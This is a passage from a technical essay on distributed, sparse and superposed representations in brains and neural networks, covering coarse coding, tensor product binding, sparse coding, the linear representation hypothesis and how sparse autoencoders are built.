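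When we add the fact that gibbons don't like onions (a target of 0) and alternate between the two facts until both outputs are right, the weights settle at 0.1 for each shared unit, 0.3 for each chimpanzee unit and −0.2 for each gibbon unit. The output for gorillas falls to 0.4. If orangutans don't like onions either, it falls further, to 0.29. If gibbons and orangutans had both liked onions, it would have risen to 0.86. Hinton and colleagues describe the same behaviour in words, saying that as exceptions accumulate, the knowledge moves from the units that all apes share to those that set chimpanzees apart.

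The example works because similar things were given overlapping patterns. Random patterns would also be distributed, but what the network learned about chimpanzees would then carry over to tractors as much as to gorillas. Hinton and colleagues named the choice of patterns as one of the hard problems that learning has to solve. Overlap is also harmful when similar things need unrelated responses, as with the words "cat" and "car", which look alike but have unrelated meanings. Patterns with no overlap would prevent both this interference and generalisation.

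One experiment tested whether distributed patterns could handle arbitrary pairings. A small network learned to link 20 three-letter strings to random "meanings", each a pattern over 30 units, through 20 middle units. It was right 99.9% of the time. Removing one middle unit usually made several words slightly less reliable instead of wiping out one word. In 10,000 tests with a unit missing, the network made 140 errors, and in 83 of them it produced exactly the meaning of another word. When noise was added to the connections and the network was retrained on only some of the words, its performance on the others improved too. This would not happen in a network with a separate unit for each word. The experiment shows how a distributed code breaks down and recovers, but it provides no evidence that such a code saves units, because a network with one unit per word would also have needed only 20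 middle units.

### How many things can 100 units represent?

The case for saving units usually rests on counting patterns. Take 100 units that are either on or off. If exactly one is on at a time, they can represent 100 things. If exactly five are on, the number of patterns is

(100 × 99 × 98 × 97 × 96) / (5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1) = 75,287,520

If any number of units can be on, there are 2¹⁰⁰ patterns, or about 1.27 × 10³⁰. A pattern can carry about 6.6 bits in the first case, 26.2 in the second and 100 in the third.

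These counts greatly overstate how many things a network can use, partly because they assume that only one thing is present at a time. A local code with 100 units also has 2¹⁰⁰ states if several units can be on together, and each state represents a set of things. A dense code that uses all 2¹⁰⁰ states for single things has none left to represent two things at once. Olah (2023) points out in *Distributed Representations* that the number of states needed grows exponentially with the number of things that can occur in any combination. So 100 binary units can represent at most 100 such things.

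Noise reduces the count further. Many of the 75 million patterns share four of their five units, so if one unit drops out and another switches on, the result may be the pattern for a different thing. A safer code would allow any two patterns to share at most two units. Each set of three units could then belong to only one pattern. There are 161,700 such sets and each pattern contains ten, so the code could have at most 16,170 patterns. If two patterns may share only one unit, the limit is 495, and if they may share none, it is 20.

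A network also has to store its patterns in its connections. A network of 100 units has 4,950 pairs of units, so with one 8-bit connection per pair it can hold 39,600 bits. An arbitrary pattern of 100 binary units takes 100 bits to specify, so the network can store at most about 400 such patterns, however well it learns.

Reading a pattern back is a separate difficulty, and Hinton and colleagues give a formula for it. In their example, each written word activates u middle units, and each middle unit responds to a set of w words. An active middle unit sends input to every feature of meaning that belongs to any word in its set, and a feature switches on only if all the active middle units support it. If a proportion p of words have a given feature, the chance that it switches on for a word that lacks it is

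f = (1 − (1 − p)^(w−1))^u

Suppose there are 100 middle units, with u = 10 and w = 80. They then serve 800 words, eight times as many as a local code could, but far fewer than the roughly 17 trillion ways to choose ten units out of 100. If each feature belongs to 1% of words, f is about 0.0024. With 1,000 features, a typical word would activate its ten correct ones and two or three wrong ones. If each feature belongs to 10% of words, f is almost 1 and the output is useless. So this code improves on a local code at least when features are rare. Hinton and colleagues note that fine-tuning the weights would improve these results.

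*Localist representation can improve efficiency for detection and counting*, a commentary from 2000, argues that a distributed code needs more neurons than a local one to detect a feature equally well in noisy data.

### Coarse coding

The 1986 chapter also shows that a group of units can locate something more precisely when each unit responds less precisely, which seems paradoxical. Suppose the units have to represent the position of a dot in a square. A local code divides the square into cells and gives each cell its own unit. With 100 units, the grid is ten by ten, so a dot that moves from one side to the other produces ten different patterns.

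In coarse coding, each unit responds to a dot anywhere in a large circular zone, and the zones overlap. The pattern changes whenever the dot enters or leaves a zone, so the number of changes along a line measures the accuracy. A line crosses every zone whose centre is within one radius of it. If n zones of radius r are scattered over a square with sides of length 1, a line across it passes within r of about 2rn centres, and each of these zones produces two changes. The accuracy a is therefore proportional to both:

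a ∝ n · r

With 100 units and a radius of 0.1, the line crosses about 20 zones, so the pattern changes about 40 times. With a radius of 0.2, the pattern changes about 80 times. Each unit now locates the dot less precisely, since its zone covers about an eighth of the square. But a typical dot lies in 12 or 13 zones, and the area they share is small.

For a feature with k dimensions, the formula becomes a ∝ n · r^(k−1). An edge in three-dimensional space can need six numbers to describe, in which case doubling the radius multiplies the accuracy by 2⁵, or 32. A grid of separate cells would need about a billion (32⁶) times as many units for the same improvement.

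The formula stops working if the zones get too large. Two dots in the same zone have the same effect on its unit, so Hinton and colleagues suggest that a zone's diameter should be about equal to the distance between dots that are present together. With a radius of 0.2, the dots would have to be about 0.4 apart, and the square has room for only a few. Nearby dots also activate nearly the same units and so tend to have similar effects on the next layer. This suits many spatial tasks but not cases where a tiny difference in position requires a completely different response. The full accuracy given by the formula also depends on detecting every change, and many changes involve a single unit, so a noisy network would not achieve it.

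### Adding patterns together

So far, each pattern has stood for one thing. To represent several things at once, most models of the time simply added the patterns. Smolensky (1990), in *Tensor Product Variable Binding and the Representation of Symbolic Structures*, made this a formal principle. If Ψ is the function that assigns a pattern to each proposition, then

Ψ(p₁ and p₂ and … and pₙ) = Ψ(p₁) + Ψ(p₂) + … + Ψ(pₙ)

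Addition resembles "and" in that neither order nor grouping matters.

Some evidence suggests that trained networks behave roughly like this. Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues (2025), in *From superposition to sparse codes*, fed a vision transformer an image of an elephant, an image of a pink ball and an image of both. The sum of the first two activation vectors pointed in nearly the same direction as the third. Across ten such examples, the sum was significantly more similar to the vector for the combined image than the two separate vectors were to each other, whereas adding raw pixels brought no such gain. Ten examples are few, and comparing directions can't distinguish a sum from an average. The test is also easy to pass, since the sum of two vectors usually resembles a mixture of them more than they resemble each other.

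The main objection is that a sum does not always determine its parts. Take four things with these patterns:

A = 1100, B = 0011, C = 1010, D = 0101

A and B together give 1111, and so do C and D. The next layer receives the same input in both cases, so it cannot distinguish the two pairs.

Smolensky avoids this by requiring the patterns to be linearly independent, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others. The four patterns above fail because D = A + B − C. The patterns 1110, 1101, 1011 and 0111 are linearly independent, so all their sums are different, even though they overlap more. But n linearly independent patterns need at least n units, so a distributed code that meets this condition can represent no more things than a local code with the same number of units. If only a few things are ever present together, a weaker condition is enough, and the code can represent more things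 than it has units.

Even if one can tell which parts are present, one may not be able to tell which belong together. This is called the binding problem. If a network has one set of units for colours and another for shapes, a red circle with a blue square activates the same four units as a blue circle with a red square. The problem also arises when every colour and shape has its own unit. Klindt and colleagues give equations for their network in which "pink elephant" is the sum of "pink" and "elephant", and similarly for the ball. If these sums were exact, an elephant with a pink ball would have the same vector as a pink elephant with a ball. The equations are only approximate, however, and the differences between the actual vectors and the sums may distinguish the two scenes.

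### Ways to keep pairs apart

Smolensky's answer is to combine each thing with its role before adding. He calls the thing a filler. If the filler has the pattern f and the role has the pattern r, their tensor product contains every product of one number from f with one number from r. Let dog = (1, 0, 1), man = (0, 1, 1), biter = (1, 1) and bitten = (1, −1). Simply adding dog and man gives (1, 1, 2) whoever bites whom. With tensor products, each sentence is a pattern of six numbers, written here as one row for each filler unit:

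| | "Dog bites man" | "Man bites dog" |
|---|---|---|
| Filler unit 1 | 1, 1 | 1, −1 |
| Filler unit 2 | 1, −1 | 1, 1 |
| Filler unit 3 | 2, 0 | 2, 0 |

We find the biter in the first sentence by multiplying the two entries in each row by the matching entries of (1, 1), adding the products, and dividing by 2, the squared length of the role vector. The result is (1, 0, 1), the dog. The same steps with (1, −1) give (0, 1, 1), the man.

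Tensor products require many units. Binding fillers of 100 units to roles of 10 units takes 1,000 binding units, and another level of structure with ten-unit roles takes 10,000. If fillers and roles both have local codes, the tensor product has one unit for each combination. Exact recovery also requires linearly independent roles, so ten role units allow only ten roles. With more roles than that, the recovered filler includes some of the wrong filler. If a role is read out with its own vector and another role's vector has the same length and is at 60 degrees to it, the other role's filler is added at half strength.

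Even this does not solve the problem completely when two sentences are present at once, because the network then has two biters and two victims, and the summed pattern does not show who bit whom. Smolensky's remedy is to define roles by context, so that the dog's role is "biter of this particular man". This adds many more roles and can create new confusions. For example, a code that describes each letter only by its immediate neighbours gives "aaa" and "aaaa" the same set of letters and roles.

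Another reply is to use patterns with few active units. Suppose a network uses 1,000 random patterns, each with five of 100 units active, and the next layer registers only which units are on. Two patterns that don't overlap activate ten units, which contain 252 possible sets of five. The expected number of other patterns that fit within those ten units is about 0.003, so the pair is almost always unambiguous. But if ten things are present and together activate 40 units, about nine other patterns also fit within those units. The code would be unambiguous for pairs if it used only a small part of its capacity, but it still wouldn't show which colour belongs to which shape.

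A network can also keep items apart in space or time. To separate them in space, it can use a different group of units for each role or position. NETtalk, a 1980s program that learned to pronounce English, had seven input groups, one for each letter in a seven-letter window. Transformers partly use the same solution, since they keep a separate vector for each token. Smolensky calls such groups registers, and a network with n of them can hold only n parts. Representing one structure at a time needs no extra groups but takes longer. Hinton and colleagues thought this might explain why people can handle only a few complex structures at once, even though their brains work in parallel.

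### What "distributed" can mean

The word has at least three meanings, and writers often treat them as one. According to LibreTexts' *Local versus Distributed Representations*, the philosopher Tim van Gelder noted in 1991 that one common meaning is simply "extended": each item takes up many units. His 1989 thesis, *Distributed Representation*, had found the essence elsewhere, in the use of the same units for several contents at once. He called this superposition, a word that researchers now mostly use for storing more features than a layer has dimensions. The third meaning is Thorpe's, that single units can't be interpreted alone. Tony Plate, whom Roy quotes, described this as equivalent to the 1986 definition, but simple codes show that the properties can come apart:

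| Code | Several units for each thing | Units shared between things | Single unit unreadable alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three identical units for each thing | yes | no | no |
| Words, with one unit for each letter in each position | yes | yes | no |
| One unit that fires for both dogs and tax forms | no | yes | yes |
| Two units for each thing, which differ if it is present and match if it is not | yes | no | yes |
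| ASCII, the binary code for text characters | yes | yes | yes |

The first code still works after losing a unit, which people often consider an advantage of distributed coding in general, but it is otherwise local. In the fourth, each unit is on half the time whether or not the thing is present, so one must read both units to learn whether it is. Spratling and Johnson (2004), in *Neural Coding Strategies and Mechanisms of Competition*, use the ASCII example and argue that neither readability nor the number of active units distinguishes local from distributed codes. A unit becomes readable once someone invents a word for what it responds to, even though the network has not changed. The number of active units grows with the number of things present, as with the warning lamps. Spratling and Johnson conclude that "local" and "distributed" describe how a network represents a particular stimulus,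 so the same network can use both kinds of code.

Van Gelder himself later doubted definitions of this kind. His encyclopedia entry *Distributed vs. local representation* suggests that defining distribution by how items correspond to units may be a mistake, and that its essence might be some other property.

Whether a code looks distributed also depends on the axes, because rotating a local code makes it look distributed. Olah considers this a trivial sense of "distributed" because the rotation doesn't change the geometry. Smolensky notes that if every unit outputs a weighted sum of its inputs, local and distributed versions of a network can behave identically, though damage to a unit affects them differently. This equivalence fails with nonlinear units.

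Olah also distinguishes between two kinds of distributed code, which is relevant to the 1986 case. Suppose a network has to represent 16 objects, one for each combination of four colours and four shapes. It could use eight units, one for each colour and shape, with two active at a time. Or it could number the objects in binary, which takes only four units. Both codes use patterns over shared units, but only the first generalises sensibly. A red circle and a red square share the unit for red, so what the network learns about one carries over to the other. In the four-unit code, it carries over to whichever objects happen to have similar binary codes. People claim both generalisation and a large number of patterns as advantages of distributed codes, but there is a trade-off between the two.

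## Sparse coding: a few active elements out of many

A sparse code has only a few elements active on any one input, and its supporters see it as a way to keep most of the benefits of both local and dense codes. Suppose a network has 1,000 units and represents each thing with a random set of active units. With 500 active units per thing, any two things share about 250, so whatever the network learns about one strongly affects the other. With 20, two things share 0.4 units on average, and there is almost as little interference as in a local code. There are still about 3.4 × 10⁴¹ ways to choose 20 units out of 1,000, although noise and limited storage make most of them unusable. Related things can share ten of their 20 units, so that what the network learns about one generalises to the other, and losing one unit removes only a twentieth of a pattern's activity.

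There is no agreed cut-off for calling a code sparse. *Neural correlates of sparse coding and dimensionality reduction* notes that definitions differ and that researchers sometimes disagree about which codes qualify.

### Natural images and edges

Sparse coding grew out of research on vision. In 1959 Horace Barlow argued that the retina removes redundancy from visual input so that a limited number of nerve fibres can carry as much new information as possible. His 1972 neuron doctrine included the principle that sensory systems represent a stimulus as completely as they can with as few active neurons as possible.

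Later theorists first studied redundancy between pairs of signals, such as the similar brightness of neighbouring pixels. But an edge in a photograph involves a relationship among many pixels, which pairwise correlations don't capture. *Binary Sparse Codes* (Ramos, SaCouto and Wichert, 2026) recounts David Field's 1994 argument that exploiting such structure requires a code in which each unit is silent for most images and fires strongly when a particular structure appears.

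In 1996 Olshausen and Field, in *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code*, tested this on photographs. They described a small patch of an image, I, as a weighted sum of basis functions φ, which are themselves small images:

I(x, y) = Σ aᵢ φᵢ(x, y)

The basis functions are the same for every patch, while the coefficients a change from patch to patch. Their algorithm searches for both by minimising

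E = Σ [I(x, y) − Σ aᵢ φᵢ(x, y)]² + λ Σ S(aᵢ/σ)

The first term penalises errors in rebuilding the patch. The second penalises activity that is spread over many coefficients, λ sets the balance between the two, and σ is a scaling constant. Olshausen and Field tried three versions of S, including |x| and log(1 + x²), with similar results. For example, the codes (1, 0) and (0.71, 0.71) have the same Euclidean length, but with S = log(1 + x²) and σ = 1, the penalty is 0.69 for the concentrated code and 0.81 for the spread-out one. When two basis functions overlap and either could account for part of a patch, the penalty shrinks the coefficient of the one that fits less well.

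Olshausen and Field trained 192 basis functions on patches of 16 by 16 pixels from ten photographs of natural scenes. After about 400,000 patches, most of the functions looked like short pieces of edge or stripe, each with its own position, orientation and width. Simple cells in the primary visual cortex respond to the same kind of pattern, although the training objective has no term for edges. Principal components analysis, which uses only pairwise correlations, instead gives patterns that extend over the whole patch. The learned functions matched real cells only roughly in their measurements. They were on average 1.3 times as long as they were wide, compared with about twice in simple cells, and covered 1.1 octaves of spatial frequency, compared with about 1.5.

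The coefficients were sparse in the statistical sense, with most values near zero and heavy tails. Their kurtosis was 20, compared with 7 for random basis functions under the same penalty. The penalty log(1 + x²) is almost flat near zero, so it shrinks small coefficients without setting them to exactly zero.

Olshausen and Field concluded that the two objectives, preserving information and keeping the code sparse, are enough to explain the main spatial properties of simple cells. They left open why some simple cells prefer one direction of motion and how cells at later stages get their more complex responses. Their result doesn't show that the brain optimizes for these objectives, because other objectives lead to similar filters. In *Emergence of Sparse Representations from Noise*, Bricken, Schaeffer and colleagues (2023) trained a ReLU network with one hidden layer to remove random noise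 they had added to small colour photographs, with no penalty on activity. A unit close to ReLU's threshold passes noise on, so training kept each unit well below the threshold unless its preferred pattern was present. The more noise they added, the fewer of the 10,000 hidden units were active on each input, and many units developed edge-like filters. Sparse activity may therefore be partly a by-product of coping with noise.

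### Memory and energy

Another argument comes from the theory of memory. In 1969 David Willshaw and two colleagues proposed a network that stores pairs of on-off patterns. Every input unit connects to every output unit, and all connections start switched off. Storing a pair switches on every connection between an active input unit and an active output unit. At recall, an output unit turns on if it has a switched-on connection from every active input unit.

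Suppose there are n input units and n output units, and each random pattern has k active units. After M pairs, the share of connections that are on is

q = 1 − (1 − k²/n²)^M

An output unit that should stay off turns on by mistake if all k of its connections from the active inputs happen to be on, which has probability q^k. Each recall therefore produces about n · q^k mistakes. The connections can hold the most information when about half of them are on. With q = 1/2, the network makes about one mistake per recall if

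k = log₂(n)

Günther Palm published this result in 1980. For a network of 1,024 units, the optimum is ten active units, which lets it store about 7,300 pairs. If half the units were active, it could store only about 15 pairs at the same error rate. Each pattern would carry more information, but the total would still be roughly 40 times lower. Ramos and colleagues describe about log₂(n) active units as the optimum for the number of patterns, but it is the optimum for total information. With four active units, the network could store more pairs, about 12,700, but each pattern would carry less than half as much information as one with ten.

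The calculation assumes random patterns and a connection between every pair of units, and neither assumption holds in a brain. For the medial temporal lobe, which has about a billion neurons by the earlier estimates, the formula gives an optimum of about 30 active neurons. The same estimates imply about two million active neurons for each familiar thing. Palm's result is a good reason to expect sparse codes in a memory, but it doesn't explain how sparse they are in this region.

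Spikes also use a lot of energy. Ramos and colleagues cite a 1998 estimate by Simon Laughlin and others that sending one bit takes about 10⁴ molecules of ATP, the cell's fuel, at a chemical synapse and 10⁶ to 10⁷ with spikes. In 2001 David Attwell and Laughlin calculated that the brain's energy supply allows at most about 15% of neurons to be active at once, and in 2003 Peter Lennie put the limit well below 1%. These estimates differ widely, but under either one the brain seems to lack the energy for half its neurons to fire at once. This limit explains why activity is low, but not what the active neurons represent. It also doesn't apply to most artificial networks, since ordinary hardware usually does the same multiplications whether an activation is zero or not.

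### Doubts about sparse coding in the brain

Some neuroscientists think their field has accepted sparse coding too readily. Spanne and Jörntell (2015), in *Questioning the role of sparse coding in the brain*, argue that it has trade-offs, the most serious being a reduced ability to generalise. Lund University's *Researchers question what happens in the brain when we think* quotes Jörntell saying that a brain with sparse coding could "only learn exactly what was happening on a specific occasion". Spanne and Jörntell also doubt the measure of sparseness and the experimental evidence for sparse coding, and think silent synapses and inhibitory neurons can provide the learning speed and memory capacity that others had credited to sparse coding alone.

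This is true if the patterns for different occasions share no units, but sparse patterns can overlap when the occasions are similar. The objection is therefore strongest against extreme sparsity, and the best degree of sparsity may depend on the task. In a model of the cerebellum, *Task-dependent optimal representations for cerebellar learning* found that sparse codes suit sorting inputs into random categories, while denser codes suit tasks in which the output depends on the input in a structured way. Even for random categories, an extremely sparse code worsened generalisation by adding noise. However, in the model of *Sensorimotor transformation via sparse coding*, a sparse network generalised better than a dense one to new target directions. That task is structured, so other details of a model must matter too.

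The recordings are also hard to interpret. Barth and Poulet, in *Experimental evidence for sparse firing in the neocortex*, report that a minority of neurons produce most of the spikes. But Buchan (2019), in *Stimulus selectivity and brain state underlie sparse activity*, points out that trial-to-trial variability, anaesthesia or brain state can make activity look sparse. *Dual-feature selectivity enables bidirectional coding in visual cortical neurons* describes neurons in the visual cortex as "distributed rather than strongly sparse". It cites evidence that cells in the primary visual cortex are only moderately selective, and that some types respond to a large fraction of natural stimuli.

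This can be consistent with the macaque recordings described earlier, in which about 0.5% of cells reached half of their maximum response to a given image, because a cell can respond to many images and still rarely reach half of its maximum. Whether the code is sparse then depends on how much the weaker responses affect the rest of the brain.

### Features as directions

In artificial networks, sparsity need not be in the units. The linear representation hypothesis holds that a network represents features as directions in activation space. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, write it as

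f(x) = Az(x)

Here x is an input text, f(x) is the activation vector of d numbers, and z(x) lists the values of m features, such as how positive the text is or whether it mentions a dog. Each column aᵢ of the matrix A is the direction of one feature, so the activation is a sum of these directions weighted by the feature values. This has the same form as Olshausen and Field's equation, with activations in place of pixels. If each text has only a few of the features, most entries of z(x) are zero, and f(x) has a sparse description in terms of the columns of A even when most neurons are active.

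The best linear probe for reading a feature can point in a different direction from the feature itself. Suppose "cat" has the direction (1, 0) and "happy" has (1, 1). The dot product of the activation with (1, −1) gives the exact value of "cat", because "happy" contributes 1 − 1 = 0. The dot product with (0, 1) gives the value of "happy" in the same way. Garg and colleagues call the two halves of the hypothesis linear representation (activations are sums of directions) and linear accessibility (a linear probe can read each feature).

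*A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two versions of the hypothesis. In the strong version, all the features a network uses are directions, though some people require only that nearly all are. In the weak version, some features are directions.

An early sign of linear structure was that word pairs with the same relationship often have similar vector differences. For example, subtracting "queen" from "king" gives roughly the same vector as subtracting "woman" from "man". How often this works depends on the test. GloVe word vectors reportedly gave the right answer for 75% of the analogies in one set but fewer than 30% in a larger one.

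Whether a probe finds a feature also depends on how the feature is defined. Neel Nanda and colleagues studied OthelloGPT, a small transformer trained on records of games of Othello. Linear probes were only 62–75% accurate at telling whether a square held a black or a white piece, but 99% accurate at telling whether the piece belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent. From the first test alone, the researchers could reasonably have concluded that the network did not represent the board linearly.

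Several studies have found features that lie along circles and other curves, which counts against the strong version. The weak version is almost impossible to refute, because one linear feature is enough to make it true, and failing to find a direction for one feature doesn't show that others aren't linear. Lee and colleagues therefore question whether it should be called a hypothesis. They recommend making claims about a particular model, layer, feature and data set, which evidence can contradict.

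### How superposition arises

A space with d dimensions has room for only d directions at right angles to one another. If a network represents more features than that, some directions must overlap, and reading one feature then picks up part of another. This is the cost of superposition. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) made it possible to watch a network accept this cost. The experiment works as follows:

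1. The researchers generate lists of feature values, z. Each feature is zero most of the time, and some features count more than others in the score.
2. A matrix A compresses the m feature values into d < m hidden numbers, h = Az.
3. The same matrix, transposed, maps the hidden numbers back to m values. The model then adds a bias b and applies ReLU.
4. Training adjusts A and b to reduce the squared error, ‖z − ReLU(AᵀAz + b)‖².
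5. The researchers inspect the columns of A to see which features have a direction of their own, which share, and which the model has dropped.

For each feature beyond the first d, the model can either drop it, which causes an error whenever the feature is present, or store it along an overlapping direction, which causes interference. Storing it is better when features are rarely present, because they seldom occur together and ReLU can remove much of the remaining interference. With dense features, the trained models gave each of the most important ones its own dimension and dropped the rest. They stored more features in the same number of dimensions when the features were sparser.

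The packing is often regular. For example, three features in two dimensions can form a triangle, with 120 degrees between each pair of directions. If only the first feature is active, with value t, the readings are t, −t/2 and −t/2. ReLU sets the negative readings to zero, so the recovery is exact. If two features are active with the same value t, their readings are t/2, half the true value. If all three are active with the same value, the directions cancel and the hidden vector is zero, so no method can distinguish this input from one with no active features.

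Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, give a measure of how much of a dimension each feature gets:

Cᵢ = ‖aᵢ‖⁴ / Σⱼ (aᵢ · aⱼ)²

The sum runs over all features, including i itself. A feature whose direction is at right angles to all the others has C = 1. In the triangle, each feature has C = 1/(1 + 1/4 + 1/4) = 2/3, and the three shares add up to two dimensions. The toy models also produced pairs of opposite directions (C = 1/2 for each feature), tetrahedra (3/4) and pentagons (2/5).

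Superposition can depend on heavy-tailed feature values as well as on sparsity. Shi and colleagues describe a related model by Adam Scherlis and others that uses a quadratic function instead of ReLU. In that model, sharing dimensions is optimal for some features only if the kurtosis of the feature values, a measure of how heavy their tails are, exceeds that of a normal distribution.

Polysemantic neurons don't prove superposition, though people often cite them as evidence of it. Rotating a local code makes its neurons polysemantic but leaves the feature directions at right angles. Shi and colleagues also cite work by Victor Lecomte and others showing that polysemantic neurons can arise by chance from random starting weights, even when a layer has enough dimensions to give each feature its own. To show superposition, researchers need to show that the feature directions overlap and that the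 features can still be read back.

### Two features in one dimension

The smallest example of superposition has two features and a single hidden number. Shi and colleagues work it out in full. Each feature is 1 with probability p and otherwise 0, independently of the other, and the network stores their difference:

h = z₁ − z₂

A ReLU decoder estimates the first feature as ReLU(h) and the second as ReLU(−h). The best linear decoder estimates the first as p + h/2. The table shows the results for the first feature when p = 0.1.

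| z₁, z₂ | Probability | h | ReLU reading of z₁ | Best linear reading of z₁ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0.81 | 0 | 0 | 0.1 |
| 1, 0 | 0.09 | 1 | 1 | 0.6 |
| 0, 1 | 0.09 | −1 | 0 | −0.4 |
| 1, 1 | 0.01 | 0 | 0 | 0.1 |

The ReLU decoder is wrong only in the last row, where the two features cancel. Its mean squared error is therefore p², or 0.01. The variance of the feature is p(1 − p), or 0.09, so the share of variance that the decoder explains is

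R² = 1 − p² / (p(1 − p)) = 1 − p / (1 − p)

This is 0.89 for p = 0.1 and 0.99 for p = 0.01, and it approaches 1 as the features become rarer.

The linear decoder is slightly wrong in every row of the table. Its mean squared error is 0.045, half the variance of a feature. The variance of h is 2p(1 − p). Each feature contributes half of it, and a linear function of h can't separate the two halves, so R² is 1/2 however rare the features are. The linear decoder does better than the other decoder only if p is above 1/3.

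A poor linear probe score therefore doesn't prove that a feature is missing. In the example, a single ReLU unit in the next layer could recover the feature almost perfectly while a linear probe misses half of its variance. But the code works only if the two features rarely occur together. If p is 1/2, the ReLU decoder explains none of the variance.

### How wide a layer has to be

With many features, interference comes from several sources at once. A linear probe bᵢ for feature i gives

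bᵢ · h = Σⱼ zⱼ (bᵢ · aⱼ)

For an accurate reading, bᵢ · aᵢ has to be close to 1 and the contributions of the other active features have to be small. Suppose at most k features are active at once, with values between −1 and 1, and the error must stay below ε. It is enough if every product bᵢ · aⱼ between different features is smaller than ε/k. If we choose m directions at random in d dimensions and use them as probes too, the largest product is roughly √(log m / d). Setting this equal to ε/k gives, up to a constant,

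d ≈ k² log m / ε²

Garg and colleagues prove that no choice of directions and probes can do much better. For a fixed error, the width must be at least on the order of (k² / log k) · log(m/k). The required width grows nearly quadratically with k, the number of features active together, but only logarithmically with m, the total number of features. If k stays fixed, the number of features one layer can store therefore grows exponentially with its width.

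Nonlinear methods need far less room. Compressed sensing, a branch of signal processing, recovers a sparse list of values from a small number of weighted sums. One method, basis pursuit, considers all the lists z that would produce the observed h and picks the one with the smallest sum of absolute values. For a suitable matrix A, it recovers every list with at most k active features exactly if the width is of the order of

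d ≈ k log(m/k)

With a million features, of which ten are active, k² log m is about 1,380 and k log(m/k) is about 115. With 100 active, they are about 138,000 and 920. The gap widens as more features are active, although these figures are not real layer widths because the formulas leave out constants.

Garg and colleagues also find that adding a bias and an activation function to the linear probe hardly increases the number of features a layer can store. This is compatible with the example with two features, where ReLU made a large difference, because the example allows complete failure when both features are present, which happens in 1% of cases for p = 0.1, while the bound requires a small error for every combination of k features.

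A linear readout needs much less width if it can fail occasionally. Vompa (2026), in *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition*, shows that for a fixed set of k active features, a linear readout works with high probability at a width of about k log m. In the worst case, all k interfering contributions have the same sign, so they add up. With random directions, some are positive and others negative, so their sum typically grows like √k instead of k, and squaring this gives a width proportional to k. The quadratic bound may have little relevance to ordinary use, since a network needs to process only the inputs it receives. It matters more for a probe that must never fail, for example on inputs that an adversary has chosen.

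In practice, k may also grow with m. If each feature is active with a fixed probability, more features are active at once in a larger set. *Toy Models of Superposition* concludes that the number of features a layer can hold then grows only in proportion to its width, with a constant of proportionality that increases with sparsity.

### How to build a sparse autoencoder

Compressed sensing requires a known matrix A, but nobody knows the feature directions of a trained language model. A sparse autoencoder estimates the directions and the feature values together. The toy model compresses features into activations and then recovers the features, whereas a sparse autoencoder expands activations into a longer list of feature values and then rebuilds the activations from that list.

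Researchers first run the language model on a large amount of text and record the activation vectors h at one place in the network. The autoencoder then computes

z = ReLU(W_e h + b_e)

ĥ = W_d z + b_d

The encoder matrix W_e and bias b_e produce the code z, which usually has many more entries than h. The decoder matrix W_d and bias b_d turn the code back into ĥ, an approximation of h. The columns of W_d are the learned dictionary and play the part of the columns of A. Training adjusts the matrices and biases by gradient descent to minimise

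L = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σ zᵢ

while the language model itself stays unchanged. Since ReLU makes every zᵢ zero or positive, the second term is the L1 norm of the code.

A higher λ leaves fewer active elements but makes the reconstruction less accurate. For a single dictionary element of length 1, present in the activation with strength s, the value of z that minimises (s − z)² + λz is s − λ/2, or zero if that is negative. With λ = 0.2, a strength of 1 becomes 0.9, a strength of 0.5 becomes 0.4, and a strength of 0.08 becomes zero. The penalty therefore removes weak activity and also makes strong activity look weaker than it is.

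The L1 penalty also needs a limit on the weights. Otherwise, the autoencoder could halve every entry of z and double every entry of W_d, which would leave the reconstruction unchanged and cut the penalty in half. A common solution is to keep every column of W_d at length 1. Another type of autoencoder avoids the penalty by keeping only the k largest entries of z and setting the rest to zero. This doesn't shrink the strong entries, but it requires choosing k in advance, and the simplest version gives simple and complex inputs the same number of active elements.

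Researchers tried sparse codes on word vectors long before they applied them to large language models. In one test of how easily people can interpret a code, participants see several words that score high on one element and one word that doesn't, and try to pick the odd one out. Klindt and colleagues recount that in 2012 Brian Murphy and others raised the success rate from 46% to 92% by replacing the usual dimensions with sparse, non-negative ones. But the two kinds of vector predicted people's behaviour and brain activity about equally well.

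*Sparse Representations in Artificial and Biological Neural Networks* (Bricken, 2025) includes an influential study that applied a sparse autoencoder to a one-layer transformer. Some of the learned elements responded to Arabic script, to DNA sequences, or to base64, a way of writing computer data as ordinary characters. When the researchers held the Arabic element at a high value, the model produced Arabic text. A dictionary (the full set of learned elements) with 512 elements had one for base64, but a dictionary with 4,096 had three, one of which was specific to base64 that decodes to plain text. The size of a dictionary is therefore not a count of the model's features.

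Standard sparse autoencoders are also limited by their simple encoder, which computes the code in a single step with one linear map and a ReLU, so the guarantees for basis pursuit don't apply. Olshausen and Field instead solved a small optimisation problem for each image to choose the coefficients jointly. Vompa proposes an autoencoder that refines its code over several steps and reports better recovery of the features. Even with an ideal encoder, the loss would only reward a short and accurate description of the activations, regardless of what they mean or how later layers use them. The loss may also have more than one solution, and retraining from another random start can give a different dictionary.

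### Activity, codes and weights

"Sparse" can describe the activity of neurons, the code of a learned dictionary, or the weights of a network. Neuron activity is sparse if most neurons in a layer are inactive on a given input. A dictionary code is sparse if a few learned elements are enough to rebuild the activation, even if every neuron is active. Weights are sparse if most of them are zero. After training, the same weights are zero for every input, while the active neurons and dictionary elements can change from one input to the next.

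Sparse activity, sparse codes and sparse weights can occur separately. Suppose all 1,000 neurons in a layer are active, and an autoencoder with 16,000 elements reconstructs the activation from 50 of them. The neuron activity is fully dense, but the code uses only 0.3% of its elements. The autoencoder's weights may also be dense, with each element reading from and writing to all 1,000 neurons, which takes 32 million weights. Conversely, a network with very sparse weights can have dense activity. If each unit has just one incoming connection, from an input that is always on, every unit can be active all the time.

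Arguments for one kind of sparsity often don't support the others. The argument that spikes use energy applies to the activity of neurons, so it is no reason to expect a language model's activations to have a sparse description in a learned dictionary. Likewise, a successful sparse autoencoder doesn't show that the model's neurons are sparsely active.

A low share of active units can also be misleading if the same few units always fire, as in the earlier example with eight units. Bricken and colleagues point out that an L1 penalty can have this effect, because it can leave many "dead" units that never fire. Deleting them leaves a smaller network with a dense code. In their own networks, trained with noise, no units were dead, and different inputs activated different units.

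## Graded activity with a long tail

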